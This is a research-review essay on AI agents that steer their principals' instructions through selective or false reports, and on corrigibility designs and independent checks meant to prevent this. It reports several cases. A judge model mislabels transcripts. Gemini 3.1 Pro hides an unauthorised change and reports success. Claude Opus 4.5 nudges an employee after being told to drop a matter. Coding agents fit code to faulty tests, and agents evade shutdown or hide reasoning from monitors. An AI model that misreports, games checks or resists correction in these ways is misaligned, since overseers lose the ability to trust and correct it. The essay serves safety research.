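The experiment began when the researchers noticed suspicious labels from a Claude judge, and they chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend. They didn't look equally hard for values that GPT, Gemini or other models might defend, so those models' low error rates don't show that they would report accurately when the truth threatened something they favoured. Claude's high error rates also don't show how often it would mislabel an ordinary software test, where it would probably have no moral objection to the accurate answer.

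All the refusals came from one model and were about two subjects. Calling a judge several times on each transcript improves the estimate for that transcript, but doesn't show what would happen with other subjects. Some of the labels are also debatable, for example where the model raised a concern and then followed a later instruction. The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand, and judges built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with their labels. Even if some labels are wrong, that can't explain why the same judge changed its answer when only the consequence changed.

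The judges may also have recognized signs of a test. Lynch and colleagues chose their main case studies from runs in which the model didn't mention a possible test, but a model can respond to such signs without mentioning them. They cite other work in which suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness raised its rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario from 0% to about 7%. It is hard to say which way such awareness would shift the labels, because a judge might behave better under observation or might object more readily when a prompt seems artificial.

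### Other experiments that change the stakes

An earlier experiment found a smaller effect that didn't clearly depend on the direction of the consequence. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models judge whether each of 1,520 responses was safe. They varied one statement in the prompt, which said that developers would retrain low-scoring models, shut them down, or release high-scoring models to millions of users. A fourth version mentioned no consequence.

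The largest shift on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, came when a version of DeepSeek-R1 judged borderline responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequence, and 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to wide release. Most shifts were much smaller. The detailed results, averaged over the paper's two collections of safety tests, show a shift of 0.3 to 2.6 points towards "safe", depending on the judge and the consequence. The averages in the paper's summary are higher, at 2.2 to 3.5 points.

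Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be stricter when a model might be widely released, since an unsafe model would reach more people. The judges were more lenient instead, so they suggest that judges react to high stakes in general without working out the consequences. But the design can't settle this, because a "safe" verdict helps the model under review in every condition, so a judge that wanted to help that model would also be lenient each time. Separating the two explanations would require a condition in which a high score harmed the model, as in the reversed prompt used by Lynch and colleagues.

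The paper also reports that the DeepSeek-R1 judge never mentioned the consequences in its reasoning across 4,560 judgments, and concludes that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the bias. But this result comes from a keyword search, and the keywords included common words such as "consequence" and "production". Finding no matches in so much text about harmful requests is surprising, so the search may have been faulty.

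Models may also change a report to protect someone from its consequences. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models sometimes introduced errors into their answers to protect another model. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), tested whether they did this only for other AIs. Models graded a colleague whose record was bad enough to fail. A low grade would get an AI colleague shut down or a human colleague dismissed. Across four models, the rate of misreporting didn't differ significantly between AI and human colleagues.

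That makes loyalty to other AIs a less likely explanation, though the small samples could have hidden a real difference. The replication also found that models generally protected a colleague more when the two had worked well together before. It reports how much misreporting rose above a baseline, not how many grades were false, and it didn't investigate why the models misreported.

Xu and colleagues' paired tasks also keep the facts fixed, but the added conditions mostly changed what the agent stood to gain or lose, or how easily it could avoid detection. They didn't systematically vary what the principal would tell the agent to do next, so an agent that lied to win a better ranking might have done so whatever instruction it expected.

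### Accounts that influenced people

Lynch and colleagues also describe a simulation in which an assistant's reports gradually led an employee to act. Claude Opus 4.5 played the assistant in a fictional version of Anthropic, where it found evidence that the company was about to overstate the safety of a new model. It raised the problem with its managers, who told it to drop the matter. After the release, it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

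The assistant then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was afraid of losing her job. It gave her a link to files she wouldn't have found by herself, told her other companies were praising the misleading result, and warned her that the evidence might soon disappear. It also told her it wasn't asking her to be a whistleblower. Jenny eventually decided to raise the question in a channel that outside researchers could read, and asked the assistant to help with the wording.

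The assistant's reports had thus led someone to tell it to do what it already wanted done. Lynch and colleagues describe its updates as factual, so its influence came from which facts it chose to report. But Jenny had also approached the assistant several times without prompting, and its reasoning showed moral conflict more than a calculated plan. Another model played Jenny, so the case doesn't show how a real employee would have responded.

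The researchers couldn't reliably measure how often this happens, because each message could look reasonable by itself. In another run of the scenario, Claude Opus 4.7 refused to give Jenny its observations. It explained that sharing them would mean using her to continue pursuing a matter it had promised to drop.

In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment it had been told to run. It reasoned that the team would probably restart the experiment if it cancelled it openly. It then made an unauthorised change and reported that the run had finished successfully, without mentioning the change. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked directly whether anything was missing from the report. Hiding the change therefore helped the agent avoid an instruction to run the experiment again.

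Gemini 3.1 Pro hid an unauthorised change in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario and disclosed one in another eight. In 12 of the runs it suggested that it might be in a test, so it may behave differently in real work. In a separate run, the project lead caught the agent, and it decided to confess because it expected the resulting investigation to delay the project. The confession, though true, was also an attempt to influence what people did next.

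### A test of the whole loop

The labelling experiment isolates the effect of a consequence on the judge's report, but it ends after one report, and the judge receives no further instruction. The prompt also usually states how the developer will use the label, whereas an agent on a long project would have to predict how its principal will respond. The agent might also change its report for a more mundane reason than the judge had, such as getting an easier next job. Testing this would require measuring, over many rounds, what the principal tells the agent next and what the agent gains from it.

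The build example could provide such a test. An experimenter decides which of twenty builds are sound, then gives an agent each build in turn, with a test log that makes the answer clear. The agent reports on each build in its own words. A principal who sees only the report says "continue" or "repair", and the agent does that job and receives a score for it.

The experiment has three versions, all with the same builds and logs. Continuing is the easier job in the first version, and repairing is easier in the second. In the third, the experimenter chooses the next job at random before the agent writes its report, and tells the agent that the report can't change the choice. The three causes of false reports lead to different predictions across these versions.

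| Cause of false reports | Continuing is easier | Repairing is easier | Next job already fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No change | No change | No change |
| Habit of giving good news | "Sound" too often | "Sound" too often | "Sound" too often |
| Steering towards easier work | "Sound" too often | "Unsound" too often | Accurate |

An agent might both habitually lean towards good news and prefer easy work. Its reports would then lean towards good news even in the last version, and comparing the other two versions with that one would show how far the prospect of an easier job changed the reports. The long tasks built by Xu and colleagues could be a model for the timetable, because both versions of each task introduce the same new facts in the same order.

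The experimenter would also need to know how much the reports changed the instructions. Since the agent is software, she can copy the whole run at the moment it reports, then give the principal in one copy the agent's report and the principal in the other an accurate one. Any consistent difference in their instructions comes from the agent's report, and the difference in the agent's scores on the next job is how much the agent gained.

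Copying runs would also save a lot of work. In the earlier example with a naive principal, the agent succeeded 69% of the time with accurate reports and 90% if it always reported "sound". If it falsely reports "sound" for only a fraction f of the unsound builds, its success rate is

0.69 + 0.21f

An agent that does this for one unsound build in five gains only 4.2 percentage points. An experimenter who compared separate runs would need about 1,800 builds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, even if the results were independent. With copied runs, she can compare only the cases where the agent's report was false. She would need about 29 of those, which she could expect to find in roughly 200 builds.

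Running many rounds would show whether the agent learns to steer. The experimenter could let it remember earlier rounds and discover for itself which reports lead to easier jobs. Halfway through, she could swap the difficulty of the two jobs without changing the builds. A steering agent should start slanting its reports the other way once it notices the swap, while an agent that is cheerful out of habit should carry on as before. The principal could at first be a simple program that believes every report. Later versions of the experiment could use people, who might become suspicious and give the agent a reason to be more careful.

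The experiment should also let the agent say openly that it would prefer the easier job. Many of the Claude judges declined to label when they had the option, and an experiment that allowed no objection might count a preference as steering when the agent would otherwise have stated it directly. Checking the report for false statements would not be enough, because the agent might omit the one failed test. Someone who sees only the report could estimate the chance that the build is sound, and the experimenter could compare that estimate with the log. Running the experiment on a model before and after it trained on whole projects could show whether that training had taught it to steer.

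## Can an agent inform its principal without a reason to steer?

A useful report changes what the principal says next, so a designer can't ask for an agent that has no influence on the principal. To allow accurate reports but rule out steering, the designer has to say which instruction a report should lead to.

### What should she end up saying?

One possible standard is the instruction the principal would give if she had seen everything the agent saw. In the build example, sound builds always pass the start-up test, so anyone who reads in the log that a build failed twice and then passed knows it is faulty and says "stop". An agent that mentions only the pass gets a different instruction, so its report fails the standard. An accurate report that changes her instruction from "stop" to "continue" meets the standard.

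The standard is harder to apply when the agent has seen more than its principal has time to read. Suppose the agent has 200 findings and she has time for ten. One finding is a fault that corrupts customers' records, and she would stop the project if she knew about it. If the agent chose ten findings at random, she would hear of the fault only 5% of the time. The standard rightly requires the agent to include it, but nobody can confirm that the agent chose well without reading the other 190.

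An agent could also meet the standard dishonestly. If it invented a security problem, the principal would stop the project, as she would have with full information, but then order the wrong repair. Her reasons therefore matter as well as her instruction. An agent could also meet the standard by waiting to ask until Thursday, when a deadline will make her say "continue" even if she has all the facts.

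Another candidate is the instruction she would have given after a fixed, neutral report, such as a form her company wrote before the project began. If the form lists the result of every test run, the agent can't hide its retries, and with three runs per build she is right 96% of the time. But the form has no line for corrupted records, because nobody expected them. If the agent mentions them, she gives a different instruction than she would have given after reading the form alone, so by this standard the most useful sentence in the agent's report is undue influence.

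She could instead judge the instruction later, when she knows how the work turned out. If a faulty build crashed, she would regret having said "continue". But when the agent hid its retries, 35% of the builds with a reported pass were sound, and she would not regret continuing with those, even though she had only been lucky. Her later opinion also depends on what the agent tells her in the meantime. If it convinces her that failed tests are mostly noise, she will endorse instructions she would once have thought reckless.

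### When the agent can change what she wants

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a more general form of this problem. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. It isn't clear which of the two requests the assistant should follow. In another version, the assistant has learned in training that Alice is easier to satisfy if it soothes her worries about her health. It does so, and she stops worrying and is truly content with her fast food. The soothing messages are reports that led to her instruction to order it.

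The usual model of an agent has a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she judges what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score well under one and badly under another. If no policy is best under every θ she could reach, someone has to choose which θ should count.

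Suppose an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Under his present preferences, he scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and under his new preferences he scores each further one at +100. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores he gives will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. An agent could do something similar to its principal by spending the first week of a project persuading her that failed tests don't matter. She may dislike that week's reports, but afterwards she will approve nearly anything the agent ships.

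Carroll and colleagues prove that this can happen in a fairly broad class of cases, where the person has two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance, and the change can't be undone. If the person's average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help. For example, clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it.

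The paper then compares eight notions of what an AI should aim for when it can change the person it serves.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything before | Her earlier objections no longer count at all |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start, applied to everything after | She can't change her mind, and the AI may still change her |
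| Natural shifts | Those she would have come to without the AI | The AI can't help her to better ones, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the AI may not alter how it develops | Often the AI may do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Hers of the present step only | Some influence takes only one step, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers consider correct | Someone must choose it, and the AI may still change her |
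| Unambiguous desirability | Every state of mind she could reach must prefer the AI's policy to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Each notion either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Even an AI that serves a person's initial preferences can change him. In the paper's example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him, and he becomes a poet and finds that he hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him, even though this loses 10 points per step under his current preferences.

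The strictest notion can rule out accurate reports. Suppose that 70% of builds are sound, so the principal continues unless she hears otherwise. The agent could convince her that failed tests are noise, but it reports failures accurately instead, and she stops the faulty builds. If the agent had convinced her, she would regard those stops as pointless delays and prefer an agent that told her nothing. That hypothetical objection is enough for the strictest notion to exclude accurate reporting.

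The three standards for reports have rough counterparts in the table. Judging an instruction later resembles final reward, the neutral form resembles natural shifts, and the fully informed principal is a privileged choice. That choice is easier to defend for a report about a build than for Derek's decision about whether to write poetry. When an agent falsely reports that a build is "sound", the principal's views before and after the report differ because one of her beliefs is wrong, and she can check the log to find out which. Derek has no such record to check. The mathematics treats both cases alike, and Carroll and colleagues show that the same influence can look desirable when the story around an example is changed. Someone therefore has to decide from outside the model whether a person has learned something or been fooled, and for many reports about software they can do so by checking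 the facts.

The model also leaves out the principal's wish not to be steered, which Christiano's argument depends on. Its reward functions can reflect a preference about influence only indirectly, through what they score highly. Carroll and colleagues suggest having the reward functions score changes from one state of mind to another. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

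### Planning as if the instruction will stand

A designer can still remove particular reasons for steering. Everitt and colleagues analyse several designs that take away an agent's reason to tamper with its own goal. These designs can be applied to reports if we treat the principal's current instruction as the goal. For example, the principal might have told the agent to continue, but would say "stop" if she knew that one of its forty tests had failed.

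An ordinary agent adds up the rewards that it will receive under whatever goal it has at each step. An agent can instead score the whole future by the goal it has now. If S is the state of the world, Θ the goal and k the present step, the sums are

ordinary agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

current-goal agent: Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The current-goal agent gains nothing from an easier instruction, because its current score gives no credit for success at a different job. But it may want to keep the instruction it has. If its principal says "stop", the agent will obey, and the job it now cares about won't get done. An agent that anticipates this leaves the failed test out of its report, just as the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds walked around the user who would have corrected it.

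To remove this motive, Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that plans as if its current goal will never change. When it receives a new goal, it adopts that goal and plans the same way. It gains nothing by avoiding a correction, because its plans never account for one. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so she corrects it and it collects diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning naturally produces agents that ignore future goal changes, and that some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm, produce agents that account for them.

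Their claim that such an agent has no reason to influence its goal depends on two assumptions. The first is that the goal affects the world only through what the agent does, and the second is that the score depends on the state of the world and not on which goal the agent has. Instructions often violate the first assumption. A principal who says "continue" may also assign a colleague to help or tell a customer that the launch is going ahead. An agent that would finish its job faster with the colleague's help has a reason to seek the "continue", even if it ignores every effect on its own goal.

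Even when both assumptions hold, the agent no longer has a reason to hide the failed test, but it has no reason to mention it either. If mentioning the test takes any time away from the job, the agent will leave it out. The design keeps the agent from resisting a correction, but the principal can't make the correction until somebody tells her what is wrong.

### Treating her instructions as evidence

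An agent could pursue what its principal really wants and treat everything she says as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. In their model, nothing the agent does changes what she really wants, so it can't give itself an easier goal. Its only reason to influence her instructions is to make them more informative.

This conclusion assumes that the principal's instructions affect the world only through the agent, that they reveal nothing else about how the world works, and that the score doesn't depend on what she says. If her instructions also revealed which server was about to fail, for example, the agent might try to get her to give one in order to find out.

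An agent that wants informative instructions can have a reason to report honestly. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether its principal is hurried or cautious. If she is hurried, she will continue with any build that is at least 25% likely to be sound, but if she is cautious, she will require 80%. Tests indicate that the current build is 50% likely to be sound. If the agent reports that figure, a hurried principal will say "continue" and a cautious one will say "stop", so the agent can tell from her answer which she is. If it reports that the build is certainly sound, she will say "continue" either way, and the agent can't tell.

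Now suppose the tests show a 90% chance that the build is sound. She would answer "continue" to an accurate report whether she was hurried or cautious, so the agent would learn more about her by claiming 50%. If she answers "stop", the agent learns that she is cautious, but it continues because even a cautious principal would accept a 90% chance. The agent was trying to do what she wanted, yet it gave her a false report and ignored her answer. The helpful assistant that disguised a computer to discover its user's preferences had a similar motive. Everitt and colleagues give a cruder example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

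The agent also has to know how what she says depends on what she wants. It can't learn this from experience, since it never sees what she wants, so a designer has to specify it. A mistake can make the agent ignore a real correction. Suppose it is 95% sure that she wants it to continue. It believes that she says "stop" 90% of the time when she wants it to stop, and 10% of the time by mistake when she doesn't. After a "stop", the probability that she means it is

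(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

and the agent carries on. If she really says "stop" by mistake only 1% of the time, the correct figure is 83%, and it should have stopped.

The problem is worse if the agent has misled the principal. A designer might assume that she usually picks the action that serves her aims, which presupposes that she knows the situation. After a misleading summary, her instruction may reflect the summary more than her aims, and the agent may misread it.

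Direct learning therefore gives some protection against selective reports. An agent that wants to know whether its principal would tolerate a failed test has a reason to tell her about the failure. But if the agent is already confident it knows her answer, it gains nothing by asking.

### The goal she would have set

Designers can avoid specifying how a principal's words relate to her wishes by tying the agent's goal to what she would have said in different circumstances. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with another version of their envelope example. The agent must maximise the reward function that someone would have written in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still open the envelope and write its own message, but it would learn nothing from that message about what the person would have written.

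In general, the designer picks a safe policy that has little influence on the principal, and the agent pursues the goal the principal would have set if the agent had followed that policy. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent then has no reason to influence the goal it is actually given, except to learn more about the counterfactual goal. They assume that the actual goal affects the world only through the agent, gives no information about how the world works, and isn't itself part of what gets scored. If people respond to the same causes in the actual and counterfactual situations, the agent can learn from experience how the principal would have reacted.

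Armstrong and colleagues tested this on the grid where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. They compared the standard agent, which adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first, with a counterfactual agent. The counterfactual agent's safe policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the right career for it is whatever she would say. They trained each agent 1,000 times in each of four situations. The table shows the average reward for each agent's best policy, scored by the mother's answer.

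| What the parents will say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either answer, but they agree | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first two situations, the counterfactual agent already knows what the mother would say, so it goes straight to the money or the stethoscope, while the standard agent makes its pointless trip or refuses to ask. When the parents answer independently, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer, and half the time it pursues a career the mother wouldn't have chosen. The counterfactual agent walks farther to ask the mother. When the parents are sure to agree, the two agents behave identically.

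These results show that the method removes the odd behaviour, but the comparison favours the method by design, since Armstrong and colleagues took the counterfactual agent's goal as the correct one. The parents' answers also don't depend on anything the agent tells them. A principal's answers do, so the agent would have to predict how she would have responded to a report she never read. Her company could collect evidence by sometimes sending her only the safe report and recording her response.

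For reports, the safe policy might be to send the company's standard form. The agent would then carry out the instruction the principal would have given after reading that form, whatever the agent actually told her, so it couldn't get an easier job by slanting its report. This works well with the form that lists every test result, but badly if the safe policy is silence. In the original example, where only 30% of builds are sound, a principal who hears nothing always says "stop". Even when the agent truthfully reports a sound build and she says "continue", the agent still treats "stop" as its goal.

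The failure would be more serious if customer records were corrupted. The agent mentions the corruption, and she tells it to stop everything. But the form has no line for corrupted records, so she would have said "continue" if she had read only the form, and the agent continues despite her order. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy.

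They suggest combining the designs as a safeguard. The agent learns its goal by direct or counterfactual methods, but plans as if its way of learning will never change, so it has no reason to stop the principal from changing how it learns. If it starts ignoring her, she can switch it to following her current instruction. But she has to notice the problem first, and she may know little about the agent's behaviour beyond what it reports.

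The counterfactual design removes one motive for selective reporting, the hope of getting a different goal. An agent that wants a colleague's help or a server's password can still gain by leaving something out, because the principal grants these based on what she actually believes.

### Making a correction cost nothing

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an existing goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. The paper first appeared in October 2025 and was part of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The construction has three steps. The agent gets a way to refuse updates to its goal at no cost. Each action then earns an immediate reward equal to how well the agent expects it to serve the original goal if updates are refused, whether or not the agent refuses them. Finally, the agent gets a small bonus for accepting. In symbols, the reward for action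 a is

R_C = Q(a, refusing updates) + δ if it accepts updates

where Q is the expected long-run score under the original goal and δ is the bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

Giving an agent the power to refuse corrections can make it more likely to accept them. If it can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to put effort into preventing the request, and the bonus then gives it a reason to accept. In the build example, suppose finishing the job is worth 10 points by the original goal and stopping early is worth only 2. Mentioning the failed test subtracts 0.1 points for the time it takes, inventing a convincing cover story subtracts 1, and the bonus is 0.5.

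| What the agent does | Original goal, must accept a "stop" | Transformed goal, refuses | Transformed goal, accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the failed test | 1.9 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Invents a cover story | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Leaves the test out | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.5 |

If the principal asks about failed tests, the agent can't simply leave one out. Under the original goal, the cover story then scores 9 to the truth's 1.9, while under the transformed goal the agent does better to tell her the truth and accept the "stop". But if she doesn't ask, the agent does best to leave the test out, because saying nothing takes slightly less effort than adding a sentence. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage the agent from preventing updates when doing so has no downside for it, and advises developers to make sure that disrupting an update always has one. Omissions are hard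 to penalize in this way, since a selective report is usually shorter than a complete one.

The transformation also preserves whatever else the original goal rewards. Suppose that goal is to succeed at as many of the principal's instructions as possible. Her next instruction is then an ordinary event rather than an update to the goal, and the agent still scores higher if her instructions are easier. An agent with the transformed goal would let her shut it down or retrain it, but it would still have the motive that Yudkowsky described. Hudson relies on the original goal to make the agent keep people informed enough to know when to intervene.

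Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and performs as well as one with the original goal until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that an action's effects don't depend on the agent's goal. That assumption might fail if the principal can read the agent's reasoning and responds to its motives.

The earlier version of the paper reports two experiments with agents on grids. In the first, an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time, and a button could disable the tile. With the tile active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs. Ordinary agents did so in 8%, and a large reward for shutting down raised that only to 9%. Hudson also trained agents that had no way to refuse. In 80% of runs, they went to the button first to prevent the request. An agent that must obey every instruction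 has the same reason to influence its principal before she gives one.

In the second experiment, agents gathered ripe and unripe fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually led to a request to change their policy. Agents with the transformed goal accepted at least 95% of these requests, while ordinary agents refused a similar share. The agents with the transformed goal learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised pieces, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. They kept picking unripe fruit where nobody was watching.

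*Corrigibility Transformation* also tests language models that write code, changing only their prompts. Hudson reports that, with the new prompts, the models much less often disguised their written reasoning to avoid being caught and shut down by a monitor. This test is the closest to a reporting loop because the monitor relied on what the model wrote. But disguising reasoning takes some effort, so the result doesn't show that the method would also prevent a model from leaving something out when that takes no effort.

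### Making her able to correct it

The designs so far are meant to stop an agent from caring about corrections to its goal. Max Harms proposes instead that enabling those corrections should be the agent's whole goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, which he wrote with Ram Potham, sets out a plan for training such agents. The agent's overriding aim would be to make its principal better able to understand, guide, correct and control it. It would volunteer its doubts and possible flaws, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. Any other task would matter to it only because its principal had asked for it.

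Of these designs, only this one directly counts a selective report as a failure. Leaving out the failed test makes her less able to correct the agent, whether or not the omission does any harm and whether or not the agent wants a different instruction. Under this design, an agent choosing among 200 findings would report the ten that most improve her ability to put things right. The corrupted records would be near the top, because the damage grows while she doesn't know about it.

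Potham and Harms include short stories that developers could use to train a model. In one, an agent finds the refrigerator door open and closes it, because spoiled food can't be recovered. It then tells the principal, in case she had an urgent reason to leave the door open. In another, the principal tells the agent to throw out all the food in the pantry, but it gives the good tins to a food bank. This counts as a failure in the story because the agent was pursuing something other than her control. The stories use an invented word, "anapartistic", for the desired behaviour because language models already associate "corrigibility" with unhelpful ideas such as balancing the interests of several parties.

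An agent with this aim might still have reasons to influence its principal. She can correct more mistakes if she has read the whole log, so the agent might exaggerate a risk to get her to read it. She would then misjudge that risk but know more about the rest of the project. Whether the agent would do this depends on how its goal weighs her understanding of one point against her control over the whole project. Potham and Harms propose using a formal measure of corrigibility as a reward in training, which would have to settle such cases.

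They expect the aim to reinforce itself, because an agent that wants its principal to be able to correct it should also want to get better at making that possible. This resembles Christiano's basin of attraction. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results. It proposes training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and testing whether the behaviour survives further training and deliberate attempts to break it.

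Some of the training methods Potham and Harms propose could reward an agent for only appearing transparent, a problem the goal doesn't have. They criticise current training for rewarding models that look aligned, yet several of their own methods would have people or other models grade an agent for deference and transparency. A grader who reads only the agent's ten findings can't tell whether it left out the one about the customers' records. An agent that wrote openly about its minor doubts and omitted the serious fault could score as well as an honest one, so the graders would need their own access to what it found.

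## What makes instructions less dependent on the agent's own account?

An agent can steer its instructions only if its report departs from what it knows, the principal relies on that report, and the agent gains from the resulting instruction. The designs considered so far mostly try to remove the gain. Developers and principals can also limit what a report may claim, or give the principal evidence that the agent didn't write. They can do either without knowing what the agent wants.

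### A check that catches half the faults

In the running example, 30% of builds are sound, and an agent that always reports "sound" gets the naive principal to continue with every build. Suppose her company adds a test that the agent can't run or edit. The test passes every sound build and catches half of the faulty ones, and she stops whenever a build fails it. In a hundred builds, she now correctly continues with the 30 sound ones and stops 35 of the 70 faulty ones, so she is right 65% of the time.

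This is a large improvement, but she would be right more often if she ignored the agent and stopped every build, which is the right choice 70% of the time. A build that passes the test is sound with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%. That is too low to justify continuing, but she continues because the agent has told her the build is sound. If the test catches a share c of faulty builds, she is right 0.3 + 0.7c of the time, so the test has to catch more than 4/7 of them (about 57%) before she does better than by stopping every build.

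| What she has besides the agent's report | Faulty builds she continues with | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 30% |
| A check that catches half of the faulty builds | 50% | 65% |
| Two such checks that miss the same faults | 50% | 65% |
| Two such checks that miss faults independently | 25% | 82.5% |

Having a second AI model review the agent's work may add little if that model accepts the same weak evidence. It may also share the agent's values, like the Claude judges that mislabelled another Claude model's refusals. Any check covers only what someone thought to check, so a test that only confirms a program starts won't reveal corrupted customer records.

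The check makes the principal less reliant on the report and reduces what the agent gains from a false one. Earlier, the agent raised its success rate from 69% to 90% by always reporting "sound". With the check, the principal orders a repair for half of the faulty builds, so the same strategy raises the rate only to 79.5%, which is still half of the earlier gain. On a faulty build, a false report raises the agent's chance of success by 0.3 if the check misses it. Since the check catches half of these reports, lying leaves the agent worse off on average only if the penalty for each caught report is greater than 0.3.

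### A record the agent can't edit

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested coding agents against records they couldn't change. Each agent worked in a sealed environment. A program outside it signed a log of every command and file change the agent requested, then reran the tests on a copy of the finished work. In some tasks, one test contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, each time by fitting its code to the faulty test.

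Fixed rules applied to the record, such as a search for values copied from the tests into the code, caught 27 of 55 cheats by three Claude models. A language model that read the full record caught all 55. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the record rather than be replaced by it.

The same judge also caught all 55 when it read only the agents' final reports, because every report admitted the cheat. But the agents wrote those reports only because Ghosh asked for them.

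### Asking for what is missing

After each task, Ghosh asked the agent to write a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. Before this request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned the special case in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they had written no visible text. A principal who saw only that the tests had passed would have had no reason to stop.

The agents had already passed when they received the request, and no further job depended on their answer. An agent that expected its principal to send it back to do the work properly might have been less open. Other models may also be less open about cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 cheating episodes. GPT-5.6 sometimes dropped a rule required by the specification, then truthfully reported that "all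 five tests pass" without mentioning the dropped rule, which would have mattered most to the user.

A principal can make such omissions harder by asking specifically where the agent departed from the specification, how many times it ran each test, and what it changed between runs. An agent that wants to hide a retry then has to lie or refuse to answer.

She can also ask for this information in every report. Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of completion state what the agent checked, under which conditions, which record supports the claim and what remains unverified. The agent could have reported that the plugin that hung had started with a mock client, and that nobody had tried it with the real program's services. The user would then have known that his own attempt was the first real test. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions with such reports.

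The agent also needs an acceptable way to say that it hasn't finished. In Ghosh's pilot, Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, worked on impossible tasks and could submit its work as "done" or "not done". One version of the instructions told it not to edit the tests and added, "If the tests cannot all pass, say so." With that version, the model reported failure in all 12 runs. Without the added sentence, it claimed to be done in four of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem each time. Half of the runs without the sentence also put more pressure on the model, but two of the four claims came from each half.

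Written rules can also leave an agent with less to hide. On 60 impossible tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the ordinary instructions. It cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, and once when told not to write special cases for the tests. Its results on ordinary tasks didn't get measurably worse. These figures count cheating in the work, so they don't show that the rules made its reports more honest.

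A rule meant to stop an agent from steering its later instructions would have to cover selective reports as well as dishonest claims. Xiao and colleagues want developers to treat honest reporting as a software requirement and to test it again after every update. They count a report as a bug if the agent was supposed to report faithfully but made an explicit claim that conflicted with its own judgement. This definition leaves out omissions and implied claims, which keeps it clear enough to test, but an agent that mentioned only the run that passed would still satisfy the requirement.

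### No "done" without a passed check

A developer can build the requirement for evidence into the software that runs the agent. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, describes a system for agents that work without supervision.

A language model turns the goal into a list of steps, each with a check that a computer can run, such as a set of tests. The agent works on one step at a time. After each attempt, the system runs the check and records the result. If the check fails, the agent can try again up to a fixed limit, after which the system stops the job and records why. The system marks the job "done" only if every check has passed, however confident the agent is.

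Deng proves that a job marked "done" has met its goal if three assumptions hold: no check passes when it should fail, the system never marks a job "done" without the required checks, and the checks together cover the whole goal. A check that is too strict may keep a finished job from being marked "done", but it won't produce a false success.

The assumption about coverage is the hardest to satisfy, because a language model writes the plan. In an early test, the goal was a function that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects attacks. A weak model produced a plan for a function that adds two numbers. The agent wrote that function, it passed the checks, and the system marked the job "done". Deng then added an audit before work begins. A simple program checks the plan for file names and certain requirements from the goal, and if the plan passes, another language model compares it with the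 goal.

Deng's main comparison tested Goal-Autopilot against StateFlow on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. StateFlow also works through a series of steps, but it can declare success without passing a check. It falsely claimed success in 33.7% of 750 runs, while Goal-Autopilot did so in five runs (0.67%). But Goal-Autopilot solved none of the tasks, and in the other 745 runs it stopped without claiming success.

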